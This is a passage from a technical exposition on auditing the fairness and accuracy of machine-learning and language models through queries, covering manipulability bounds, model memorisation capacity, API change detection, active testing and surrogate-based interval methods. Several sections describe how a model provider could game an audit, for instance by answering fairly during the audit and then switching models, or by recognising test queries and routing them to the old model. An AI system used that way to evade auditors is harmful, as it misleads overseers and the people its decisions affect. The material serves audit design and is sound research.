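With probability 1 − δ, every model in the version space therefore has a gap within

2R(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / n )

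of the observed one, where R(H) is the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples of this size. The square root is the error of an ordinary random audit, and 2R(H) is the price of protection against a later change. If R(H) is 0.01, for example, 4,099 queries per group keep the total error within 5 percentage points. Direct estimation takes 1,476. For a class that can fit any labelling of the sample, the bound is useless.

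An auditor who estimates R(H) by training models on coin-toss labels may miss the best fit, and would then underestimate R(H) and overstate the audit's guarantee. The bound is also loose for simple classes. With 1,476 queries per group and a linear rule on ten features, the worst-case formula based on the VC dimension gives 2R(H) ≤ 0.44, while counting labellings gives a total error of 0.06 on a list of 22,268 applicants.

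### When the class can fit any answers

At the other extreme, the class contains every labelling of the inputs. Godinot and colleagues prove that the μ-diameter is then exactly

2 − (share of group 1 queried) − (share of group 0 queried).

The proof compares two models that both keep all the audited answers. Among people the auditor did not query, one model approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, and the other does the reverse. The two models' approval-rate gaps differ by the unqueried fraction of group 1 plus the unqueried fraction of group 0, which is the largest difference the audited answers allow.

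Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 300 in group 1 and 700 in group 0. An auditor who spreads 100 queries proportionally queries 30 applicants from group 1 and 70 from group 0, a tenth of each group. This lowers the μ-diameter from 2 to 1.8. To lower it to 0.1, which corresponds to a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the auditor has to query all 300 applicants in group 1 and 630 in group 0, or 930 in total. Querying both groups proportionally would take 950 queries.

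Godinot and colleagues call this theorem "No need to aim". Actively selecting individuals can't help, because the formula contains neither their features nor their answers. The split of queries between the groups does matter, because each query reduces the diameter by 1/300 in the smaller group (group 1) and by 1/700 in the larger one. For example, 100 queries to group 1 alone leave a diameter of 1.67. But the auditor can fix this split in advance and pick people at random within each group.

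For a million applicants with the same proportions, a diameter of 0.1 takes 930,000 queries, while direct estimation still takes 2,952.

### Models with a limited memory

Few real model classes can label all inputs in every possible way. Godinot and colleagues study the cases in between using "dictionary models", which store decisions for m applicants and refuse everyone else. These models can approve any set of up to m people, so the class has VC dimension m.

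Every approval that the auditor finds uses up one place in the memory. If m′ places are left, the company can still approve up to m′ of the people whom the auditor has not queried. The μ-diameter is

min(u₁, m′)/n₁ + min(u₀, m′)/n₀,

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups and u₁ and u₀ are the numbers of unqueried people in them. Take the same 1,000 applicants and 100 proportional queries, and suppose that the model has refused everyone so far:

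| Memory m | μ-diameter |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.61 |
| 700 | 1.80 |

With a memory of 700, the diameter is as large as for a class that contains every labelling, although the model can't approve everybody. For small memories, the choice of queries matters a lot. If a model has used all 50 places in its memory for approvals and the auditor somehow knows where they are, 50 queries reduce the diameter to zero.

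Godinot and colleagues simulated this setting with 1,000 inputs and a smaller group of 30%. With 100 queries and a memory above 70% of the inputs, random queries did as well as the best possible ones. (The comparison evidently holds the proportions of the groups fixed, since sending all 100 queries to the smaller group would do better.)

### Models that overfit harmlessly

Dictionary models are useless for lending because they don't generalise to new applicants. But many large models can memorise answers and still generalise, which is called "benign overfitting". Godinot and colleagues state this as an assumption about the model class. For any set of queries up to a certain size, and any answers to them, the class must contain a model that gives those answers and follows a chosen rule on all but a share η of the remaining inputs.

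To bound the μ-diameter, let the chosen rule be "approve group 1, refuse group 0", and then its opposite. In the running example, 900 applicants remain after 100 proportional queries. If η = 0.05, each of the two models deviates from its rule on 45 of them. One deviation changes the gap by at most 1/300, so 45 change it by at most 0.15. The two models together lose at most 0.30 of the 1.8 that perfect rules would give, and the μ-diameter is at least 1.5. In general it is at least

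2 − s₁ − s₀ − 2η(1 − s)/p,

where s₁, s₀ and s are the shares of group 1, group 0 and the whole population that the auditor has queried.

Godinot and colleagues give a much weaker bound, s₁ + s₀ − 2s − 2η(1 − s). If the auditor samples the groups in proportion, s₁ = s₀ = s and the expression is zero or negative, which gives no information because a diameter is never negative. Even with all 100 queries in the smaller group, the bound is at most 0.13. Their proof multiplies each group's contribution by that group's share of the population, which discards most of the diameter. Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, includes this work and repeats the weaker bound.

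The corrected bound supports most of the paper's conclusion that no method beats random sampling on such classes. The diameter cannot exceed 2 − s₁ − s₀, so with proportional sampling it is between 1.5 and 1.8 in the example. Choosing individuals cleverly can reduce the diameter by at most 0.3, which leaves the auditor almost as uncertain as before.

However, this assumption is stronger than it looks. Research on benign overfitting shows that models can fit noise and still perform the task that the data are informative about, but here the model has to follow group membership. It can do that only if the application form reveals the group, directly or through other features. A model that approves nearly all of one group and nearly none of the other would also be a poor lending model.

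*Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Tredan and Taïani, 2024) describes a more plausible manipulation that needs neither of these extremes: a platform makes its answers as fair as it can during the audit and later returns to its most accurate model. Suppose a lender's most profitable rule favours group 1 by 15 percentage points, but the lender uses a model with no gap while the auditor queries 1% of each group. If the model class can overfit to the audited answers without affecting other predictions, the lender can later keep those answers and apply the profitable rule to the other 99%. The gap then rises to nearly 15 points, although the auditor reported a gap near zero.

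### How manipulable ordinary models are

Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (an early and simple type of neural network), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on the three data sets described earlier, which cover students, COMPAS defendants and adults with their incomes. They tried 500 settings across these four model families, such as different maximum depths for the trees, and treated each setting as a separate model class.

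For each setting, they trained a model in the usual way and audited it with a random 10% of the data. They then searched for the largest and smallest gap among models in the class that still gave the audited answers. They define manipulability as the average μ-diameter over 15 such audits. The figures are approximate, as in Yan and Zhang's experiments.

Manipulability rose with capacity on all three data sets. On the student and income data, the most flexible classes came close to the maximum, which is 1.8 when the auditor queries a tenth of each group. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no class had a capacity above 0.2. The ranking of the classes stayed much the same when Godinot and colleagues varied the size of the audit set on all three data sets.

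Linear models had low manipulability on COMPAS and the income data at every setting, but not on the student data. The number of answers per adjustable weight helps to explain this:

| Data | People | Features | Queries (10%) | Queries per weight of a linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 395 | 43 | 40 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 21 | 617 | 28 |
| Adult income | 22,268 | 10 | 2,227 | 202 |

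A linear rule on 43 features can fit any answers for up to 44 people, so 40 answers may hardly restrict it. On the income data, the counting argument guarantees a μ-diameter of at most 0.16 if the auditor splits the 40 queries equally between the groups. The measured μ-diameters for linear models were below this bound.

### Accurate models were mostly easy to audit

An honest company chooses its model's settings for accuracy on new cases. Godinot and colleagues imitated this with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. On COMPAS and the income data, the most accurate setting in every family had a fairly low capacity and a manipulability near zero. For trees and boosted trees, this was far below what the family could reach. Results on the student data were more mixed, probably because almost any model can fit 395 records.

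This result matters as much to auditors as the rise in manipulability. A deep tree that can memorise the audit answers usually also memorises noise in its training data, so a company that wants good predictions has a reason to restrict it. A random audit of the restricted model then often gives the stronger guarantee without extra queries.

However, the auditor has to know the restriction. "Trees with at most four levels" may be easy to audit even when "decision trees" is a hard class. If the company discloses only the family, the version space contains trees of every depth, and the auditor has to assume the worst case. The company must also keep to the restriction after the audit. Otherwise, it could add a lookup table of the few thousand audited answers to a simple scorecard and then change the scorecard freely. The combined system would reproduce every recorded answer but would no longer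 belong to the declared class.

### What it costs a company to be hard to audit

A company that wants to escape scrutiny can choose its model's settings to maximize manipulability rather than accuracy. Godinot and colleagues define the "cost of exhaustion" of a model family as the test accuracy of its most accurate class minus that of its most manipulable class. This difference was below 1% in ten of the twelve combinations of family and data set. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the student data.

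Even if a company can change a linear model's settings with little loss of accuracy, the change does little to make the model harder to audit. Changing the settings moved capacity by about 0.1 on the student data and by less than 0.01 on the two larger data sets, so even the most manipulable linear class was easy to audit on those two. Boosted trees are a more serious concern because they covered almost the whole range of capacities on the student and income data, and a company could move to the most manipulable setting and lose less than 1% in accuracy. Single trees lost more accuracy because very deep trees overfit.

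Godinot and colleagues conclude that a company with large-capacity models can always game an audit without giving up much accuracy. Their measure doesn't fully support this. It compares normally trained models from two classes, which shows how much accuracy a company gives up to leave the auditor uncertain, but it doesn't include the accuracy of the replacement model the company would use afterwards. A replacement at the extreme end of the range, which decides almost entirely by group, would predict badly, while one that returns to a profitable but biased rule could be very accurate. The experiments don't distinguish these cases.

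Manipulability is also an average over random audits of honestly trained models. A company could deliberately train a model that leaves a wider range, and an auditor might find queries that leave a narrower one. Choosing the queries may help for classes of medium capacity, where the diameter varied noticeably between random audit sets.

### From small tables to language models

The theorems assume a finite list of inputs, and the experiments used at most 22,268 records. A language model accepts far more inputs, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Any realistic audit covers practically none of them, so the μ-diameter stays at 2 for a model class that contains every possible labelling of the inputs.

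Godinot and colleagues suggest handling an infinite input space by drawing a finite random sample and extending the results with standard generalisation bounds. But those bounds depend on the model class having limited capacity. If models in the class can behave arbitrarily outside the sample, even complete knowledge of the model's behaviour on the sample does not protect the audit result.

Language models can store the answers to an audit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter (one adjustable weight). At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of their largest, could store about 5.4 billion bits. A yes-or-no answer takes at most one bit, so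 the answers to 3,000 queries would fill less than a millionth of that capacity.

Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels in its own family of transformers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work on invented biographies that found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. These differences don't matter for an audit, since even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold more than a billion answers.

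The reassuring result about accurate models may not carry over to large networks. On the tabular data, the most accurate settings were restricted ones. Large networks can predict well without such restrictions, and the experiments didn't include any. But a language model's capacity to store any answers doesn't prove that a company can change its behaviour everywhere else as it likes and keep it useful. The experiments didn't measure the μ-diameter of a deployed language model, and searching for extreme models would require retraining it many times.

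Free-text answers are a smaller obstacle. Godinot notes that researchers often evaluate text generators on multiple-choice questions or other tasks with a definite right answer, which turns the output into a classification. An auditor can also ask the model for a yes-or-no decision on a loan application. The gap is then well defined for a fixed population of prompts, and the auditor can estimate it directly, as before.

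Deciding what counts as the model is harder. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression of the weights and a new system prompt (standing instructions the operator adds to every conversation) among the possible changes to a deployed model. A new system prompt can alter decisions without changing the weights, so the audit's model class would have to include the model under every system prompt the operator might write.

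### Checking for changes after the audit

When the class is too rich for a lasting guarantee, the auditor can check from time to time whether the model has changed. Resending the old queries and comparing answers is unreliable for language models, because they may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that even the probabilities from which the answers are sampled fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the hardware processes each request together with other users' requests.

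In one test for changes to a model, the auditor sends a one-letter prompt several times and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). Later the auditor repeats this, averages the values for each token in each set to smooth out fluctuations, and compares the two sets of averages with a permutation test. In experiments on five open models with ten samples in each set, the test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

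Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 public endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints of the provider Fireworks, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned them. It reacts to new hardware or software as well as to a new model, and a detected change doesn't show that the audited property has changed.

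If the auditor has a copy of the original model and knows the correct answers, Godinot's thesis suggests checking for changes with inputs that the original model got wrong. A different model is likely to correct some of these mistakes, which an unchanged model would repeat. Suppose the original is right on 90% of inputs, its replacement is right on 92%, and the two disagree on 12%. Where the original was right and the replacement disagrees, the replacement is wrong, so these cases make up at most 8% of inputs. The other disagreements, at least 4% of inputs, must be on the original's mistakes, so the replacement changes at least 40% of those mistakes. Ten queries drawn at random from the original's mistakes therefore reveal the change with a probability above 99%, compared with 72% for ten queries drawn at random from all inputs.

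Neither check is safe against a company that recognises the test queries and sends them to the old model. A fresh random audit is safer, because the company can't predict the queries. To measure the gap every month for a year and have all twelve estimates within 5 percentage points of the true gap with 95% probability overall, the auditor needs 2,470 queries per group each month. That is about 59,000 queries a year across both groups, whatever the model's capacity. Monthly audits don't protect against changes between audits, or against a company that switches models whenever it notices an audit.

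## Sampling more heavily where answers are uncertain

An auditor can often reduce the sample needed for each monthly audit, and so its cost, by sending more queries to inputs on which the model's behaviour is hard to predict and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The auditor does not need to know the model class. The correction uses only the sampling probabilities, which the auditor sets, so the estimate is right on average for a model of any capacity.

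### Dividing the queries between strata

Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary inputs, which make up 90% of the population, and on 30% of difficult inputs, which make up the rest. The overall failure rate is 3.9%, so under uniform random sampling each answer has variance 0.039 × 0.961 = 0.0375. Stratified sampling with exactly 10% of the queries on difficult inputs lowers the variance per query to 0.9 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.0299. Raising that share to a third lowers it to 0.0183, so about half as many queries are needed to match the precision of uniform sampling.

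To find the best division, let W be a stratum's share of the population, σ the standard deviation of a single answer in it, and a its share of the n queries. The auditor multiplies each stratum's observed failure rate by W and adds up the results. The variance of this estimate is

(1/n) · (W₁²σ₁²/a₁ + W₂²σ₂²/a₂).

A small increase in a₁ lowers the sum at the rate W₁²σ₁²/a₁², and likewise for a₂. At the best division the two rates are equal, because otherwise moving queries from one stratum to the other would lower the sum. Each share a is therefore proportional to Wσ, and the variance per query is (W₁σ₁ + W₂σ₂)². This rule is called Neyman allocation, and it works for any number of strata. In the example, Wσ is 0.0896 for ordinary inputs and 0.0458 for difficult ones, so the difficult ones should get 34% of the queries.

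| Share of queries sent to difficult inputs | Variance per query | Queries for a 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| left to chance | 0.0375 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 0.0299 | 1,149 |
| 33% | 0.0183 | 704 |
| 77% | 0.0375 | 1,440 |

The last column uses the normal approximation with 95% confidence. The bottom row divides the queries in proportion to the failures the auditor expects in each stratum. This saves no queries over uniform sampling, because it leaves too few for the ordinary inputs. The auditor has to allocate queries according to the uncertainty of the answers, not the expected number of failures.

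Neyman allocation is also no better than proportional allocation when all strata are equally uncertain. This is true for the lender who approved 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners, since both rates give a standard deviation of 0.3.

The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations and has to guess them from an earlier audit, a pilot sample or another model. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the auditor fixes the allocation before collecting the answers used in the estimate. If both kinds of input actually fail at 3.9%, sending a third of the queries to the small stratum raises the variance to 0.0467, so the audit needs 25% more queries than uniform sampling.

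### A probability for every input

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues extended this idea from strata to single inputs. In *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), the auditor has a pool of inputs and a surrogate model, a second model that predicts the correct answer to each of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The surrogate gives every input an acquisition score, which is the loss it expects the audited model to have there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the score is the surrogate's probability that the audited model is wrong.
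2. The auditor draws an input with probability proportional to its score, leaving out inputs already drawn.
3. The auditor obtains the correct label and records the audited model's loss.
4. If it is worth the computing time, the auditor retrains the surrogate with the new label before the next draw.

The average of the recorded losses would usually be too high, because the auditor has picked inputs that looked likely to fail. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, remove this bias with LURE, the "levelled unbiased risk estimator". For a pool of N inputs and a budget of M, let ℓₘ be the loss on the m-th input drawn and qₘ the probability with which the auditor drew it. The estimate is

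(1/M) · (v₁ℓ₁ + … + v_Mℓ_M), where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 ].

Dividing each loss by N · qₘ offsets the chance of drawing that input. On average, the result equals the contribution of the inputs not yet drawn to the pool's average loss. Adding the losses already recorded, each divided by N, gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss at every draw. LURE combines these M estimates so that each weight vₘ averages 1, whether the auditor drew the input early or late. With uniform sampling, all the weights are exactly 1.

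Suppose a pool contains four inputs, A to D, and the model fails only on A, so the true failure rate is 25%. The surrogate gives A a score of 3 and the others a score of 1 each. The auditor draws two inputs without replacement, with probability proportional to score. The auditor draws A first with probability 1/2. If A is not drawn first, it is drawn second with probability 3/5. A is therefore in the sample 80% of the time, and the unweighted failure rate averages 40%, which is 15 percentage points too high.

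LURE gives A a weight of 2/3 if it comes first and 5/9 if it comes second. The estimate is 1/3 in half of all audits, 5/18 in another 30%, and 0 in the remaining 20%, so its average is exactly 1/4.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Unweighted estimate, on average | LURE, on average | Variance of LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 1, 3, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.100 |

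The variance falls by three quarters if the surrogate correctly predicts which input the model gets wrong, and rises by 59% if it predicts a different one. LURE stays unbiased even when the prediction is wrong.

Every input on which the model might fail must have some chance of being selected. If the auditor in the two-strata example never drew difficult inputs, the LURE estimate would average 0.9% instead of 3.9%. Auditors therefore set a minimum selection probability or draw some inputs uniformly at random.

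Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE would give the exact answer after a single query if it sampled with probabilities proportional to the actual losses, but the auditor doesn't know those losses in advance. A surrogate can at best provide the probability p of a failure. For a large pool, sampling in proportion to p is no better than sampling uniformly, for the same reason as in the 77% row above. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, which is √p when a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. In the two-strata example, this gives a variance of 0.0194.

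Subtracting the surrogate's prediction from each loss can lower the variance further. The auditor applies the weights to the difference and adds the average prediction over the whole pool, so errors in the predictions cancel on average. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) proves that the best probabilities for this type of estimator are proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This is Neyman's rule applied to single inputs, and in the example it gives the same variance, 0.0183.

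### Results on language models

In the original experiments on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the easier data sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. It did worse than uniform sampling when Kossen and colleagues used a small network's own uncertainty as the score, because that score is low for mistakes the network makes confidently.

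In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided repeated retraining by putting up to 50 labelled examples into a language model's prompt and using it as a fixed surrogate. They audited Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), with and without examples in their own prompts. The models classified film reviews (SST-2), subjective and objective sentences, financial news and hate speech, and answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The pools held 2,200 to 10,000 inputs, and the budgets went up to 400 labels.

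For the Llama models on the four classification tasks, active testing lowered the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so active testing needs about a third fewer labels for the same error. The gains were much less consistent for the most accurate audited model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with examples in its prompt. The table shows the squared error of active testing for this model at 400 labels, as a percentage of the error under uniform sampling.

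| Task | Llama 7B as surrogate | Llama 70B as surrogate | Gemma 4B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 65% | 56% | 60% |
| Subjective or objective | 103% | 76% | 83% |
| Hate speech | 104% | 103% | 96% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 343% | 133% |
| Exam questions | 130% | 140% | 103% |

The worst result, on film reviews, came from wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the audited model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate was confident about these reviews and gave them low scores, so when the auditor drew one, its large loss was multiplied by a large weight. Active testing worked again after Berrada and colleagues removed the reviews with high losses. On subjective sentences, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate's scores had almost no correlation with the actual losses (−0.025), and removing inputs didn't help.

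They describe the failures on exam questions as graceful, but an error 30% to 40% above that of uniform sampling is a real loss of accuracy. When the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for the 7-billion-parameter one, the error on exam questions fell to 46% of the error with uniform sampling. An outside auditor rarely has a surrogate stronger than the company's own model, so the results in the table are probably more typical of a real audit.

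The answers in these tests were single words or letters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, studied models that write longer answers. They tried two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty as scores in LURE, and neither beat uniform sampling at 100 labels on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the audited model.

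Their own method also uses strata. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions with ten identical answers form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, ordered by how much the answers vary. Each stratum gets queries in proportion to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is the most common answer's share of the ten, averaged over the stratum's questions. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation. Because it is at most 0.5, adding 0.75 ensures that no stratum gets more than 1.67 times as many queries per question as another, compared with 4.6 times under Neyman's allocation in the two-strata example.

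Even this cautious rule saved labels on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Surrogate and audited model | Uniform sampling | Strata, same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | Qwen 3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | Qwen 3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen 3 VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

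In a further test on MMLU-Redux, proportional stratified sampling reduced the squared error to 91% of that from uniform sampling, and the approximate Neyman rule reduced it to 84%. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an auditor who knew the true standard deviations could reduce it only to 83%. To reduce the error much further, an auditor would need strata that separate easy from hard questions more sharply.

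### Saving labels or saving queries

Active testing was designed for cases in which experts have to supply the correct answers. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that work on the subject typically treats labelling as the main cost and ignores the others. The standard procedure runs the audited model on the entire pool, because the sampling scores compare its answers with the surrogate's. With a pool of 10,000 inputs, an auditor who needs only 400 labels still sends 10,000 queries.

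Berrada and colleagues also tested a version that scores inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the audited model answers only the inputs drawn. This version still worked well with the 7-billion-parameter surrogate and the 70-billion-parameter audited model. An auditor who has all the correct labels and wants to save only queries can instead score inputs by the surrogate's loss. This beat uniform sampling on three of the four classification tasks and roughly matched it on financial news. The strata of Liu and colleagues save both queries and labels, but require ten surrogate answers for every question in the pool.

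The largest reduction in queries comes from using the past results of other models. Wu and colleagues used records of how about 4,400 models answered 21,600 public benchmark questions. They learned from the older half of the models which questions tend to be answered correctly together, and used this to predict how each newer model would do. Their method updates the predictions for the remaining questions after every answer. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 queries gave as narrow an interval as 7,515 uniformly sampled ones. The advantage was small with only 0.1% of the records, and Wu and colleagues expect none without records or other information that helps with prediction.

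Few auditors of lenders have such records, but one who audits the same lender every month has last month's answers. Measuring the approval gap also requires no correct labels, so the auditor mainly needs to limit queries. Suppose that in each group the old answers identify 40% of applicants whom the lender approves with probability 98%, 40% whom it approves with probability 2%, and 20% whom it approves with probability 50%. Under the normal approximation, estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 768 uniform queries per group, 202 if queries are divided among the three strata in proportion to their size, or 138 with Neyman allocation. If the lender has changed its model since last month, the estimate remains unbiased but its margin of error grows.

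### Why a rich model class is no obstacle

These savings are compatible with the worst-case bounds. In the coin-toss models behind those bounds, every answer is equally uncertain, so σ is about ½ in every stratum and no allocation beats uniform sampling. The savings come from regularities in one particular model. A high-capacity class contains many models without such regularities, but for direct estimation the auditor doesn't have to rule them out, because the known sampling probabilities make the estimate unbiased.

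With a fixed surrogate, active testing usually reduces the number of queries by a constant factor, so halving the tolerance still quadruples the number needed. A binary search for a cut-off would need only one more query. On financial news, active testing of the large Llama model with a surrogate of the same size had a squared error of 0.00025 at 100 labels and 0.00005 at 400. With uniform sampling, the error fell at a similar rate, from 0.00052 to 0.00010.

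### Error bars for uneven samples

With stratified sampling, the auditor can estimate the variance within each stratum and use the normal approximation to compute a margin of error. The approximation gets worse as fewer queries go to the stratum where failures are rare. In the two-strata example, about 470 of the 704 queries go to ordinary inputs and yield only about five failures, too few for a reliable margin of error.

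With LURE, each draw depends on the earlier ones, but ordinary formulas ignore this dependence. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error of a single audit by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most experiments once the auditor had at least 100 labels. But Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that this resampling treats the draws as independent, so the intervals have no theoretical guarantee. They prove that the LURE estimate is approximately normally distributed when the budget is large, and give a formula for its variance. The proof requires a minimum selection probability for every remaining input, losses without extreme outliers and a variance that stabilizes as the audit proceeds.

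A budget of a few hundred queries may be too small for this result to apply. Suppose a model fails on 2% of a pool and the surrogate is confident about all of those inputs. Suppose also that each has a tenth of its uniform selection probability, the minimum that Berrada and colleagues set. An auditor who draws 400 inputs then has a 45% chance of finding no failures, compared with 0.03% under uniform sampling. LURE is still unbiased because it gives each sampled failure a weight of about 10. But if an audit finds no failures, the estimated failure rate and its estimated variance are both zero.

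Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, observed the same problem on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. They tested three methods that used a model to choose which payments to sample. With a sample of 2.5%, the methods' nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for uniform sampling, even though all three methods included a substantial share of uniform sampling. The initial model had given 39 of the fraudulent payments a fraud probability below 1%, and runs that missed these payments probably underestimated both the fraud rate and its margin of error.

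Confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage at every sample size exist, but the simple ones are far too wide. Wu, Nair and Candès calculate a margin of ±1.57 for 1,200 queries with the method that uses other models' records, even though the rate being estimated must lie between 0 and 1.

An auditor who wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with the stated probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one from bets, much like the betting tests for a gap. The auditor bets against every possible value of the average and discards a value once the wealth from betting against it reaches 1/α.

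Uneven sampling slows this down because an input with a small selection probability has a large weight. The stake must be small enough that one such answer can't make the wealth negative. If the smallest probability is a tenth of the uniform one, the largest permitted stake against the claim that a 4% failure rate is too low falls from 0.96 to about 0.10. In some of the experiments, uniform sampling narrowed the interval faster than the adaptive rules.

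## Bounding a property with a surrogate model

In active testing, the surrogate only helps the auditor choose queries, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method by Hartmann and colleagues, instead gets its result from the surrogates. The auditor trains two surrogates that reproduce every answer so far, one with the largest possible value of the audited property and one with the smallest, and expects the true value to be between these two values. In one of their experiments, stratified sampling needed 41 times as many queries as BAFA to reach the same average error. However, they used the true value to measure this difference, and in their test on a commercial model the true value was outside the interval most of the time.

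### From answers to an interval

BAFA estimates the difference in ROC-AUC between two groups. For a hate-speech detector, this shows whether it separates hateful from harmless comments better when they concern one group than when they concern another. The auditor needs a pool of inputs with known groups and correct labels, so BAFA saves queries but not labels. It works in rounds:

1. The auditor queries one input for each combination of group and label, four in all.
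2. The auditor trains two copies of BERT, an older language model with 110 million weights. Both must match the audited model's score on every queried input to within 0.01. Subject to this, one copy makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The two gaps are the ends of the interval, and the midpoint is the estimate. If half the interval's width is at most ε, the auditor stops.
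4. Otherwise, the auditor finds the unqueried inputs on which the two copies' scores differ most, queries the top 16 and returns to step 2. Combinations of group and label that are scarce among the queries so far get extra weight.

ROC-AUC depends only on how the comments are ranked, and a tiny change in BERT's weights usually leaves that ranking unchanged, so ROC-AUC can't be used directly as a training objective. Hartmann and colleagues therefore replace each comparison between a hateful and a harmless comment with a smooth function of the difference in their scores. To make the surrogate match the queried scores, they add penalties that keep growing while its scores are too far off.

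Suppose the auditor suspects that a detector works badly on comments about Black people. For a harmless comment in dialect, the surrogate with the large gap might predict a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other surrogate 0.2. If the detector returns 0.88, the auditor has to retrain the second surrogate, which will usually also raise its scores for similar unqueried comments. One answer can therefore narrow the interval by much more than one comment's share of the pool.

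Yan and Zhang's randomised procedure treats one surrogate's predictions as the model's answers when planning the next queries. Hartmann and colleagues tested how many queries a single surrogate needs to be accurate enough for this. After a few hundred queries, the surrogate ranked comments much as the audited detector did, but it reproduced the gap between the groups only after 500 to 750. BAFA therefore queries the real model in every round instead of planning with predicted answers.

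### Two audits of language models

For the first study, Hartmann and colleagues built a biased hate-speech detector. They trained HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, on data in which they had flipped many labels, more often for comments about Black people than for comments about white people. The resulting gap in ROC-AUC between the two groups was about 0.14. The audit pool was about 50,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments.

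The second study used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, and 50,000 short biographies from the Bias in Bios data set. For each biography, the model divided 100 points of confidence among 28 occupations. The audit measured whether the model distinguished professors from everyone else better among men or among women. Nobody had planted a bias here, and the gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045.

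Hartmann and colleagues ran each method with 20 random seeds and recorded when the average error first fell below ε. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Comments, ε = 0.05 | Comments, ε = 0.02 | Biographies, ε = 0.05 | Biographies, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 80 | 144 (98–190) | 148 | 340 (248–432) |
| BAFA with Bayesian optimisation | 132 | 256 (180–332) | 180 | 356 (268–444) |
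| Surrogate interval, stratified queries | 137 | 457 (320–594) | 210 | 512 (380–644) |
| Bayesian optimisation without the interval | 356 | 1,204 (864–1,544) | 100 | 772 (580–964) |
| Stratified sampling | 452 | 5,956 (1,268–7,652) | 212 | 1,748 (564–3,060) |

Bayesian optimisation here fits a statistical model to predict how useful each possible query would be, and adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues expected it to beat the simple rule of querying where the surrogates disagree, but it didn't.

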